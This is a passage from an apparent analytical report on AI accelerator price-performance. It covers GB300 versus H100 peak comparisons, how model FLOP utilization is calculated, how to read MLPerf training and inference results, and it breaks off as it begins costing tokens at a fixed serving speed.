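The highest answer is three times the lowest. The price ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.0, but that uncertainty changes any one answer by a factor of only 1.4. An analyst with limited time should therefore choose the right format before looking for better prices.

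The sparse figures used in marketing give the GB300 a smaller advantage than the dense figures at lowest precision, because sparsity doubles the H100's rate but adds only a third to the GB300's. The resulting 3.1 is a poor compromise between the other answers because hardly anyone runs the workload it describes.

For training in FP8 on both chips, the right figure is 1.6, the same as for FP16. A company that serves a model in FP8 on H100s and could serve it in FP4 on GB300s should start from 4.7, though memory speed and software will affect what it gets. TPP is a reasonable default for an analyst who doesn't know the workload, such as one estimating the total computing power an industry has bought.

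The choice of peak figure can determine whether an upgrade makes sense. At AWS's short-term rates in July 2026, the newer chip cost about 2.4 times as much to rent. A customer training in FP8 would have got almost the same peak computing per dollar from either chip, while one serving a model in FP4 would have got about three times as much from the newer chip.

The choice of peak figure can also reverse a ranking within one generation. The GB300 offers about a third more TPP per dollar than the GB200 at Epoch AI's prices. But the two chips are equally fast in FP8 and FP16, and the GB300 costs more, so it offers about 12% less performance per dollar at those precisions. For a buyer who plans to train in FP8, only the GB300's larger memory or faster softmax could justify the higher price.

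## Measuring how much of the peak is used in training

Comparing two chips by their peak performance works only if both reach the same share of their peak in training. Training runs usually reach less than half of their chips' dense peak, and some reach less than a quarter. The standard measure of this share is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Google researchers proposed in the 2022 paper on their PaLM language model.

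### Counting the work

MFU compares the arithmetic that a model requires with the most that its chips could do in the same time:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

The operations per token depend mainly on the model's size. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and most of them sit in matrices. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters. It costs about twice as much, because each layer needs one matrix multiplication to adjust its own parameters and another to pass the error back to the layer before. Two operations forward and four backward give the factor of six in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). For a run that trains *N* parameters on *D* tokens in *T*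 seconds:

MFU ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* ÷ (*T* × number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so *N* should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) also leaves the table that turns tokens into numbers out of *N*, because the model looks up entries in the table instead of multiplying by them.

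The short formula omits attention, which adds about 12 × layers × model width × sequence length to the operations per token. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). With sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 0.2 trillion operations per token to the 2.4 trillion from the parameters, or about 8%. Attention takes up a much larger share of the arithmetic for long sequences, reaching 69% at 64,000 tokens in an example from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which documents Nvidia's training software.

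Leaving attention out of MFU can make a long-sequence run look less efficient than it is. The AI company Reflection calculated MFU this way for its Beam model, which it trained on GB300s in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for the main stage of training, in which attention was only about 2% of the work, and 7.7% for a stage with 512,000-token sequences. Part of that drop probably comes from not counting attention.

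### A worked example

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 GPUs, which have the same FP16 peak as the H100 but slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 1,542 tokens per second per GPU. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 222 billion operations. Each GPU therefore performed 342 teraFLOP/s of required computation, or 35% of its dense FP16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s.

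DeepSeek gives two higher figures, 38.9% and 43.7%, because it includes attention. The lower one counts only the comparisons between each token and earlier tokens, which are the only ones the model needs. The higher one also counts comparisons with later tokens, although efficient software skips them. The 35% and 43.7% figures describe the same run, so an analyst comparing two MFU figures should first check how each treats attention.

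### Recomputed work

The backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass. If they don't all fit in memory, the software can discard some and recompute them later. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes this repeated arithmetic, but MFU doesn't. PaLM's training run had an HFU of 57.8% and an MFU of 46.2%, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026).

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, show why MFU is a better guide to value than HFU. They trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Recalculating nearly everything gave an MFU of 42.1%. Recalculating only the results that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic raised MFU to 54.2%, so training went 29% faster. HFU would not reflect this gain. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass, which raises the operations per parameter from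 six to eight and puts the slower run's HFU at about 56%, compared with about 55% for the faster run.

Researchers can also disagree about which work a model requires. *Innata-0* (2026) gives an MFU of 25% for training a video model, or 31% if the count includes a separate, already trained network that compresses the video first.

The "GPU utilization" on a monitoring screen is a different measure from MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that GPU utilization can stay high while the arithmetic units wait for data and MFU falls.

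### Which peak to divide by

DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8 but used the FP16 peak to calculate its MFU, which came to 43.7%. Using the dense FP8 peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s would halve it to 21.8%. The sparse FP16 peak is the same number and would give the same result, but using it would be a mistake because the run didn't use sparsity.

Nvidia's tests of V3 on 256 GB200s show that moving to FP8 can speed up training while lowering MFU. BF16 is a 16-bit format with the same peak as FP16 on these chips.

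| Format | Achieved teraFLOP/s per GPU | Tokens per second per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of the format's own peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 857 | 3,298 | 34% | 34% |
| FP8 | 1,048 | 4,020 | 42% | 21% |

FP8 made training 22% faster. Dividing by the BF16 peak in both cases reflects this gain, while dividing by each format's own peak shows how much of the FP8 hardware's speed the run left unused. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes training software for consumer GPUs, accounts for the 16-bit work in an FP8 run when calculating MFU. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports "BF16 MFU" even for FP4 runs, explaining that this measures effective training speed rather than how busy the FP4 circuits are. MFU calculated this way could in principle exceed 100%.

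Two analysts can use different peaks for the same chip and format. Reflection used 2,250 teraFLOP/s, the BF16 peak of a B300 variant called Max-Q, while Nvidia's GB300 page gives 2,500. With Nvidia's figure, Beam's utilization falls from 21% to 19%. Tokens per second per GPU don't depend on any of these choices, so they are the best way to compare two chips that train the same model.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

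A chip's arithmetic units sit idle when data doesn't arrive from memory fast enough. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates that one version of the H100 has to do about 214 operations on each byte it reads to keep these units busy. Large matrix multiplications reach this level because they reuse each number many times, but simpler steps such as adding two lists of numbers don't. The problem tends to get worse over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the FP16 peak of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years. At those rates, the number of operations per byte needed to keep a chip busy doubles about every two and a half years.

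Even a well-optimized step can fall far short of the chip's peak. Nvidia's attention software reaches about 55% of the 16-bit peak in the forward pass and 43% in the backward pass, and these shares are almost the same on Blackwell as on the H100's generation.

Power is another limit, since a chip that reaches its rated power has to drop below its boost clock. The H100 that Kim's team tested was close to its rated power at only 59% of its peak. Meta's training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

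GPUs that train one model together also have to exchange results. DeepSeek used up to 20 of the 132 streaming multiprocessors on each H800, or 15%, for communication instead of arithmetic. Poor placement of a job across servers can slow training more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that assigning a 512-GPU job to random servers can make it two to three times slower.

Some GPUs wait because of how engineers divide the model. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first group runs out of new data before the others finish. The Llama 3 report gives the idle time as a share of working time:

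idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (layer groups per GPU × number of small batches)

With 16 stages, 64 small batches and one group of layers per GPU, the idle share is 23%. Splitting each GPU's layers into four groups that take turns reduces it to 6%. DeepSeek measured 2.1 seconds of idle time in a 19.9-second training step.

MFU usually leaves out time lost to failures. While training Llama 3, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days but spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A cluster of 16,384 H100s running at 400 teraFLOP/s each would need 67 days to do the model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations without interruption, or 75 days if it did useful work 90% of the time.

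Reflection lost more to failures. Beam's main run restarted 103 times in 22 days, and after a typical restart it took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal MFU. These slow periods lowered the average MFU from 21% to 18%. Excluding 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work, the GPUs spent about 83% of their time on work that the run kept, so they achieved about 15% of their peak over the whole run. Anyone who multiplies MFU by this kind of share should leave the same failures out of the hours-used figure in the cost model.

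### Reported MFU since 2022

The table gives each run's achieved FLOP/s divided by its chip's dense 16-bit peak, whatever format the run used. For Beam, the peak is 2,500 teraFLOP/s.

| Model and source | Year of report | Chips | Format | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 46% |
| 530 billion parameters, Korthikanti and colleagues | 2022 | 2,240 A100 | 16-bit | 54% |
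| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 2024 | 8,192 H100 | BF16 | 43% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek | 2025 | 2,048 H800 | FP8 | 39–44% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's test | 2026 | 1,024 H100 | FP8 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's test | 2026 | 256 GB300 | FP8 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B, Nvidia's test | 2026 | 256 H100 | BF16 | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, Nvidia's test | 2026 | 256 GB200 | BF16 | 30% |
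| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 19% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40% of peak. That target suits large models that use all their parameters for every token, but small models often miss it. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 19% to 21% on H100s for Turkish legal models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

The evidence on AMD's chips is less direct. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites independent tests in which the MI300X reached about 620 teraFLOP/s in BF16, or 47% of its advertised 1,307. The MI300X was slower than the H100 despite its higher peak, and the survey attributes this to AMD's software. The software has probably improved since those tests. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes training a model on 12 trillion tokens with MI300Xs and concludes that the chips are ready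 for work at the largest scale.

*CCL-Bench* divides a GPU's work by the full length of a training step, but divides a TPU's work only by the time spent on the operations it counts. This leaves out the TPU's idle time and so overstates its utilization relative to the GPU's.

### Has MFU changed between generations?

MFU fell from 54% on the A100 to 41% on the H100 and 19% on the GB300, but the models changed as well as the hardware. The A100 and H100 figures come from models that use every parameter for every token. The GB300 figure comes from Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, which needs more communication and splits its arithmetic into smaller pieces.

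Nvidia's tests are a better comparison because they use the same models and software on each chip. For Qwen3 in BF16, MFU was nearly the same on the H100 (32%) and the GB200 (30%). For DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, the share of the FP8 peak used rose from 19% on the H100 to 21% on the GB200 and 25% on the GB300.

These tests also have weaknesses. Nvidia forced the model to spread tokens evenly across its sub-networks, which isn't guaranteed in a real run. It also used 1,024 H100s for V3 but only 256 of the newer chips, and smaller clusters are easier to keep busy. Nvidia's H100 result of 1,412 tokens per second per GPU also looks slightly low, since DeepSeek got 1,542 on H800s, which have slower links.

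Software can also change MFU quickly on a new chip. Nvidia reported in June 2026 that the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 had risen from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s in three months, which brought it to 33% of the FP8 peak. One change was to run attention in 8 bits instead of 16. A test soon after launch can therefore understate the speed a chip will eventually reach.

MFU has stayed about the same from the H100 to Blackwell in 16-bit training and has probably risen in FP8. Beam shows that a large run on new hardware can still get a much lower MFU than Nvidia's tests.

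### What a fall in MFU does to a doubling time

To convert a trend in peak price-performance into a trend in achieved price-performance, an analyst multiplies the gain by the change in MFU. Over *t* years:

achieved doubling time = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(gain in peak per dollar × new MFU ÷ old MFU)

Suppose peak FLOP/s per dollar doubles in a two-year generation, close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 trend, while MFU falls from 40% to 30%. Achieved FLOP/s per dollar then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, and its doubling time is 3.4 years instead of 2.0. The same single fall matters much less over ten years, when it reduces the gain from 32-fold to 24-fold and lengthens the doubling time only to 2.2 years. The doubling time would stay at 3.4 years only if MFU fell by a quarter every generation, which would leave it below 10% after a decade.

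The peak and the MFU have to refer to the same number format. If an analyst takes the trend from FP16 peaks but divides the throughput of recent runs by FP8 peaks, MFU will appear to fall sharply only because the denominator changed.

### The GB300 and the H100 in achieved FLOP/s per dollar

In Nvidia's V3 tests, the H100 achieved about 14 billion FLOP/s per dollar at Epoch AI's 2025 prices, and the GB300 achieved about 29 billion, 2.1 times as much. The table compares this result with other evidence, using a purchase price ratio of 1.63 and the ownership cost ratio of 1.98 from the worked example.

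| Evidence | Speed per GPU, GB300 relative to H100 | Per dollar of purchase price | Per dollar of TCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 in FP8, Nvidia's tests of both chips | 3.3 | 2.1× | 1.7× |
| V3 in FP8, Nvidia's GB300 test and DeepSeek's H800 run | 3.1 | 1.9× | 1.5× |
| V3 in FP8, GB300 with June software and DeepSeek's H800 run | 4.1 | 2.5× | 2.1× |
| Qwen3 in BF16, with the GB200 standing in for the GB300 | 2.4 | 1.5× | 1.2× |
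| Beam on GB300s and Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, both in BF16 | 1.2 | 0.7× | 0.6× |

For training a large mixture-of-experts model in FP8, a dollar of purchase price buys about twice as much achieved computing on a GB300 as on an H100. Across the full range of price ratios, from 1.4 to 2.0, this advantage varies from 1.5 to 2.9 times. Comparing FP8 peaks gave only 1.6, so the GB300's advantage is larger in practice than on the data sheet. One likely reason is that FP8 training has to rescale small blocks of numbers, which the GB300's tensor cores do themselves, while the H100 uses its ordinary cores and takes extra time. The GB300 also has more memory, so it needs less recomputation, and its 72 linked GPUs can exchange results faster.

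In 16-bit training the best estimate is 1.5, close to the 1.6 calculated from peak performance. The last row of the table is a poor measure of the hardware, because Beam and Llama 3 are very different models. Still, Reflection got only about 470 teraFLOP/s from each GB300 in normal operation, compared with Meta's 400 from each H100, so a buyer shouldn't count on the speeds in Nvidia's tests.

Measured speeds also affect the choice between the GB300 and the GB200, which have the same FP8 peak. The GB300 trained DeepSeek-V3 18% faster and Qwen3 6% faster. Nvidia attributes the GB300's training advantage to its larger memory and power budget. At Epoch AI's prices, the GB300 costs about 14% more, so its achieved performance per dollar is 4% higher on DeepSeek-V3 and 7% lower on Qwen3.

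## Reading MLPerf results as evidence of hardware progress

Most of the speeds in the last comparison came from tests that Nvidia ran on its own chips. MLPerf is a family of public benchmarks in which many companies run the same models under common rules and check one another's results. It measures how fast a whole system finishes a task, so it is better evidence of hardware progress than a data sheet. But MLPerf doesn't include prices, and much of the improvement between rounds comes from software.

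### How MLPerf works

MLPerf began in 2018, and MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 members and affiliates, now runs it. The companies that compete also write many of the tests. In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, Kanter (2026) thanks the five groups that built that round's new tests. Nvidia employees chaired or co-chaired three of them, and employees of Meta and Dell chaired the other two. These people know which workloads are realistic, but their employers have a stake in which models MLPerf uses.

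MLPerf Training measures the time a system takes to train a model to a set quality target. For Llama 3.1 405B, the target is a log perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) of 5.6. The target limits what a submitter can gain from low precision. If a chip does twice as many operations per second in FP4 but the model then needs twice as many training steps, the time doesn't improve.

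Training times vary by chance. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* explains that submitters run each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest times and average the rest. That still leaves an error of very roughly 2.5% for image tests and 5% for the others. Lambda, a cloud company, advertises its 11.59 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B as the fastest result from a GB300 rack in the June 2026 round. The slowest of the five racks it lists took 11.87 minutes, or 2.4% longer. That difference is within the error, so chance alone could explain the ranking.

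MLPerf Inference measures how many tokens or queries per second a system handles when running a trained model. In the "offline" scenario, the system has all the requests from the start and can process them in any order. In the "server" scenario, requests arrive over time, and the system has to start each answer promptly and generate tokens at a minimum rate. An "interactive" scenario sets stricter limits. For DeepSeek-R1, it requires five times the server scenario's minimum token rate, according to Nvidia.

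Submitters in the Closed division have to use the same model as MLCommons' reference version, while the Open division allows a different model or training method. A comparison of chips should use Closed results, because a change in training method can cut the time even when the hardware stays the same. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* gives an example. The server maker HPE first took 475 minutes to train Llama 3.1 405B to the target on one GB300 rack. In the Open division, it cut the time on the same hardware to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up phase at the start of training, and then to 50 minutes by also using smaller batches of data.

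MLCommons also sorts systems by availability. Customers can buy or rent every part of an "Available" system. A "Preview" system must qualify as Available by the next round, and a third category covers experimental and internal hardware. Only Available systems belong in a price-performance study, because the others have no market price.

Submitters review one another's entries before publication, but MLCommons sometimes changes or withdraws results afterwards and lists the changes in a log. Vendors may also advertise a result before the review ends. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, November 2026) reported a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt on MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark of AI agents, but noted in a footnote that the result for the newer chip was still provisional.

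### The rounds of 2026

MLCommons published Inference v6.0 in April 2026 and Training v6.0 in June, each with results from 24 organizations. The training results covered 95 systems and 13 kinds of accelerator. MLCommons (2026) added two mixture-of-experts models to the training tests, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B, because most major new models now use that design.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin appeared in later rounds. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than the GB300 in September. Nvidia (2026) compares the two chips at equal GPU counts on seven tests from Training v6.1, published in November. Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast, with a geometric mean of about 1.6. The gains in peak performance on its data sheet are much larger, at 2.3 times the GB300 for dense FP4 and 3.5 times for dense FP8. Software for the new chip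 will probably close some of the gap between measured and peak gains.

Summaries of a round often don't make clear who ran which system. A table from Nvidia lists 8,192 GB300s for the fastest DeepSeek-V3 run of v6.0, at 2.02 minutes. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page says that the company scaled the same test to 8,192 GPUs using GB200s. The submitters' statements, published by MLCommons, show that these were two separate runs. CoreWeave set the record on GB300s, and Nvidia used GB200s. An analyst who combined the two pages would wrongly attribute the 2.02-minute time to the GB200.

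### From minutes to GPU-hours and dollars

A training time means little until it is multiplied by the number of GPUs:

GPU-hours = number of GPUs × minutes ÷ 60

cost of the run = GPU-hours × cost per GPU-hour

Microsoft's Azure had the fastest Llama 3.1 405B result in v6.0, taking 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s, or 965 GPU-hours. In the ownership example, a GB300 cost $3.41 per used hour. A GB200 is about 14% cheaper to buy, so $3.00 per hour is a reasonable guess. At that rate, the run cost about $2,900.

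The table applies the same two rates to other runs. The 2025 result comes from Nvidia, which describes the GPUs only as "Blackwell," so the table prices them as GB200s. It also assumes that HPE used all 72 GPUs in its rack.

| Test | Submitter and chip | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Azure, GB200 | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 | $2,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Nvidia, Blackwell, 2025 | 5,120 | 10 | 853 | $2,560 |
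| Llama 3.1 405B | CoreWeave, GB300 | 4,096 | 9.77 | 667 | $2,270 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | HPE, GB300 | 72 | 475 | 570 | $1,940 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | CoreWeave, GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 | $940 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | CoreWeave, GB300 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 | $720 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | CoreWeave, GB300 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 | $640 |

The fastest run on each model is also the most expensive. CoreWeave's three DeepSeek-V3 runs are the cleanest evidence, since they used the same chip in the same round. Using four times as many GPUs made training only 2.7 times as fast, which raised the cost by 46%. CoreWeave calls this "near-linear" scaling. Larger clusters spend more time exchanging data, and each GPU does less work between exchanges. They also tend to train on larger batches, so a model may need to process more data to reach the target.

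The two fastest Llama runs used different chips, so their GPU-hours aren't directly comparable. Azure's run would have been cheaper only if a GB200 cost at least 31% less per hour than a GB300, about twice the percentage difference in their purchase prices.

Records in MLPerf Inference are misleading in the same way. Nvidia's largest v6.0 system, with 288 GB300s, produced about 8,700 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario and 5,400 in the server scenario. The best per-GPU results for the same kind of rack were about 9,800 and 8,100. Analysts measuring hardware progress should therefore compare chips at the same GPU count, preferably a small one.

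Calculating GPU-hours is also a quick way to catch mistakes. In its statement to MLCommons, ASUSTeK reports a result of 84.85, with no unit, for an eight-GPU server on "DeepSeek 671B." If the unit is minutes, the server used 11 GPU-hours for work that took CoreWeave at least 189 GPU-hours. The figure is almost certainly for a smaller model.

### Separating software from hardware

The GB300 appeared in Inference v5.1 in September 2025 and again in v6.0 six months later. Nvidia compares the two rounds:

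| Test | Tokens per second per GPU, v5.1 | Tokens per second per GPU, v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.8× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.7× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.5× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.2× |

The geometric mean of the four gains is 1.7, all without a new chip. Nvidia credits faster GPU programs, the merging of several small programs into one, and a more even division of attention work among GPUs. At an unchanged hourly cost, the largest gain cuts the cost of a token by 64%. (MLPerf doesn't officially rank systems per GPU. Nvidia divided each system's total by its number of chips.)

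The gains were largest on DeepSeek-R1, which was added to the benchmark only in v5.1. Engineers had already spent more time working on Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with a simpler design. A first result on a new test, or from a new chip, is therefore likely to be well below what the hardware can do. Software kept improving after April, and HardverFokusz.hu reports further gains of up to 1.6 times by September.

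Mixing results from different MLPerf rounds can badly distort a trend. Suppose a new chip scores four times as high as one that came out two years earlier, but the old chip's result comes from an earlier round and software has since improved by a factor of 1.7. The hardware gain is then only 2.4-fold, and the doubling time is 1.6 years instead of 1.0.

AMD's headline speedup in MLCommons' collection of statements is a fair description of what its customers gained, but not of what the new silicon contributed. AMD reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 70B became 3.5 times as fast between its MI300X in v5.0 and its MI355X in v6.0. However, the newer run used a 4-bit format where the older one used 8 bits, and AMD says software helped speed up the MI355X itself by a double-digit percentage in seven months.

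The usual remedy is to compare both chips' results from the same round. This works only if someone has kept tuning the software for the old chip. Nvidia entered only Blackwell systems in Training v6.0 and left older chips to its partners. One of them, the benchmarking company Krai, based its entries for the older GH200 on code that Nvidia had written two rounds earlier. A same-round comparison can therefore still count some software progress as hardware progress. If the new chip is making its debut, the comparison may instead understate the hardware gain.

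### Chaining results when tests retire

MLCommons replaces tests often, so few chips several years apart have run the same one. Of the seven models in Training v5.1 in November 2025, only three were still in v6.1 a year later. Llama 3.1 405B was among those that had gone. To compare chips across a change of tests, an analyst needs a chip that has run both the old test and the new one:

gain from A to C = (gain from A to B on the old test) × (gain from B to C on the new test)

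A test that is still in the benchmark shows how much error this can add. *MLPerf Training v6.0*, an analysis of the published results by the investor site What The Chip Happened, finds that eight GB300s fine-tuned Llama 2 70B 5.4 times as fast as eight H200s. In v6.1, Rubin was 1.5 times as fast as the GB300 on that test, so Rubin is about 8.1 times as fast as the H200.

If MLCommons had retired the test after v6.0, an analyst would have needed another model for the second step. DeepSeek-V3 gives 1.94 for that step and a total of 10.5, while the recommendation model gives 1.4 and a total of 7.6. Changing the model for this one step can therefore make the total almost 40% higher. Random variation in the results matters less. If each result is uncertain by 5%, a ratio of two results is uncertain by about 7%, and a chain of three ratios by about 12%.

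Chaining may also systematically overstate progress. New tests follow current trends in model design, and chip designers build for the same models. The mixture-of-experts tests added in v6.0, for example, suit Nvidia's racks of 72 linked GPUs. If each step in a chain uses a test that favors the newer chip, the errors multiply instead of canceling out. MLCommons also has to account for new tests in its own progress chart. For v5.1, it aligned each test with Moore's law at the round in which the test began, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). The chart therefore shows how fast results improved after a test was introduced, but not how much hardware had improved before then.

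### What the results leave out

Companies choose which tests to enter. taekim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google didn't enter its newest chip, the TPU v7 ("Ironwood"), in Inference v6.0. It had entered no TPU in v5.1 either. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1 in v6.0 and told taekim that it intended to submit results later. In Training v6.0, 197 of the 227 results came from Nvidia chips. Mujtaba notes in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* that Nvidia had no rival in that round on DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 405B.

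A company with a fast chip may still skip MLPerf, since a good entry takes months of engineering and a company that keeps its chips for itself gains little from the publicity. But companies are more likely to publish results that make them look good, so the average published result probably overstates how well the hardware performs. Some of these gaps have since closed. Google (2026) published ten results in Training v6.1, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia GPUs. AMD took first place on DeepSeek-R1 in Inference v6.1 with a cluster of 512 MI355Xs, but the Nvidia systems it beat had at most 288 GPUs, so the ranking doesn't show which chip is faster. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* likewise describes the v6.0 results as only partly comparable, because vendors chose different configurations, models and scenarios.

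The results also reflect expert tuning and favorable conditions that an ordinary customer may not have. When Krai tested Isambard AI, a British public supercomputer built from GH200s, fine-tuning Llama 2 70B took 30% to 35% longer than on the same number of H200s, although both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Krai attributes most of the gap to power, since the GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700. Both systems used nearly the same energy per run.

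MLPerf's training runs are very short. Even if Azure's GB200s had run at their full FP4 peak, they would have done less than 0.1% of the arithmetic in Meta's original training of Llama 3.1 405B. The $2,900 is therefore the cost of passing a test, and is a poor guide to the cost of building the model. A seven-minute run is also unlikely to suffer a hardware failure, so its result is unlikely to include time lost to recovery. Reflection's Beam run typically needed 34 minutes to get back to normal speed after a restart.

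For measuring price-performance, the most serious omission from MLPerf results is price. A reader who saw only the results would think that training had become much cheaper. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs $7.8 million and a GB300 rack $4 million, which makes the newer GPU 1.95 times as expensive. Rubin's average speedup in Training v6.1 is 1.6, so a dollar spent on a Rubin rack buys about 20% less training than a dollar spent on a GB300 rack. Even on DeepSeek-V3, Rubin's best test, a dollar buys only as much training as it does on GB300. High memory prices account for part of the price difference, and Rubin may still be worth its price for inference or where power is scarce.

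### Benchmarks that reported prices

DAWNBench, an earlier AI benchmark that Stanford researchers launched in 2017, did publish costs. It asked entrants to report how long they took to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy and what the cloud machines cost. It ranked entries separately by time and by cost, so a huge cluster could rank first on time without ranking first on cost. The costs were easy to check because they came from public cloud prices, but entrants who used their own hardware had no such price to report. DAWNBench stopped taking new entries in 2020, when its organizers backed MLPerf instead.

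Database benchmarks have stricter rules than MLPerf. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry consortium founded in 1988, requires a price with every result. In its TPC-C test of order processing, a vendor must publish the cost per transaction per minute, based on the price of the whole system, including storage and three years of maintenance. An independent auditor certified by the TPC checks the result and the pricing before publication.

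MLPerf couldn't easily require system prices as the TPC does, because Nvidia publishes no list price and large buyers negotiate in private. It could report costs for cloud systems, as DAWNBench did, by having each cloud company attach its posted hourly rate to its entries. Training v6.0 had more than twice as many cloud systems as v5.1. Until MLPerf results include prices, an analyst has to add them from elsewhere and should use prices from about the same date as the round.

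### The GB300 and the H100 in MLPerf

The best MLPerf evidence comparing the GB300 with the H100 is a fine-tuning test in which eight GB300s were 5.4 times as fast as eight H200s. The H200 can stand in for the H100, but it has more memory, so the GB300's lead over the H100 is probably a little larger. The cost ratios from earlier comparisons still apply.

| Basis of comparison | Cost of a GB300 relative to an H100 or H200 | Fine-tuning per dollar, GB300 relative to H200 |
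|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, Epoch AI | 1.63 | 3.3× |
| TCO, worked example | 1.98 | 2.7× |
| AWS Capacity Blocks, July 2026 | 2.35 | 2.3× |

When Nvidia tested both chips on DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, the GB300 delivered about 2.1 times as much performance per dollar of purchase price as the H200. The MLPerf ratio is higher, probably because the GB300 used FP4 for much of the work, which the H200 can't do. Older software on the H200 may also account for some of the difference, since the H200 result must have come from one of Nvidia's partners.

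The test also uses an unusual kind of training called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. A company that fine-tunes models this way can reasonably expect about three times as much work per dollar of purchase price from a GB300. The earlier estimate of about a twofold gain is the better guide for training a large model from scratch in FP8.

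## Measuring tokens per dollar at a fixed speed

MLPerf Inference sets a minimum speed for some of its scenarios, but a company that sells access to a language model has to choose its own. The same GPU can serve a few people quickly or many people slowly, and a token can cost several times as much when the GPU serves only a few. A tokens-per-dollar figure therefore needs a stated speed. The usual measure of speed is interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives.

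### Why serving more users slows each one down

A model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It stores intermediate results for each token in a "KV cache" to avoid recalculating them. In the second phase, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. At each step, the GPU reads the model's parameters and the user's KV cache from memory, so the speed of decode usually depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. The wait before the answer starts is called the time to first token (TTFT), and interactivity is the speed at which the model generates tokens for the user after that.

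Several users can share one reading of the parameters if the GPU generates their tokens together. Suppose, for illustration, that reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds per step and that each user adds 0.1 milliseconds:

tokens per second per user = 1,000 ÷ (10 + 0.1 × number of users)

| Users | Time per step | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 ms | 91 | 909 |
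| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 ms | 9 | 9,091 |

Going from 10 users to 100 raises the GPU's output 5.5-fold and cuts each user's speed by 45%. Going from 100 to 1,000 less than doubles the output and makes the service very slow. This GPU can't reach 100 tokens per second per user, because even a single user has to wait for it to read the parameters from memory.

An operator can also change how it divides the model among GPUs, so many combinations of speed and throughput are possible. Benchmarkers discard any setting that another setting beats on both. The remaining settings form a curve called the Pareto frontier, which shows the highest throughput available at each speed.

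### From throughput to cost

An hourly cost turns any point on the curve into a cost per token:

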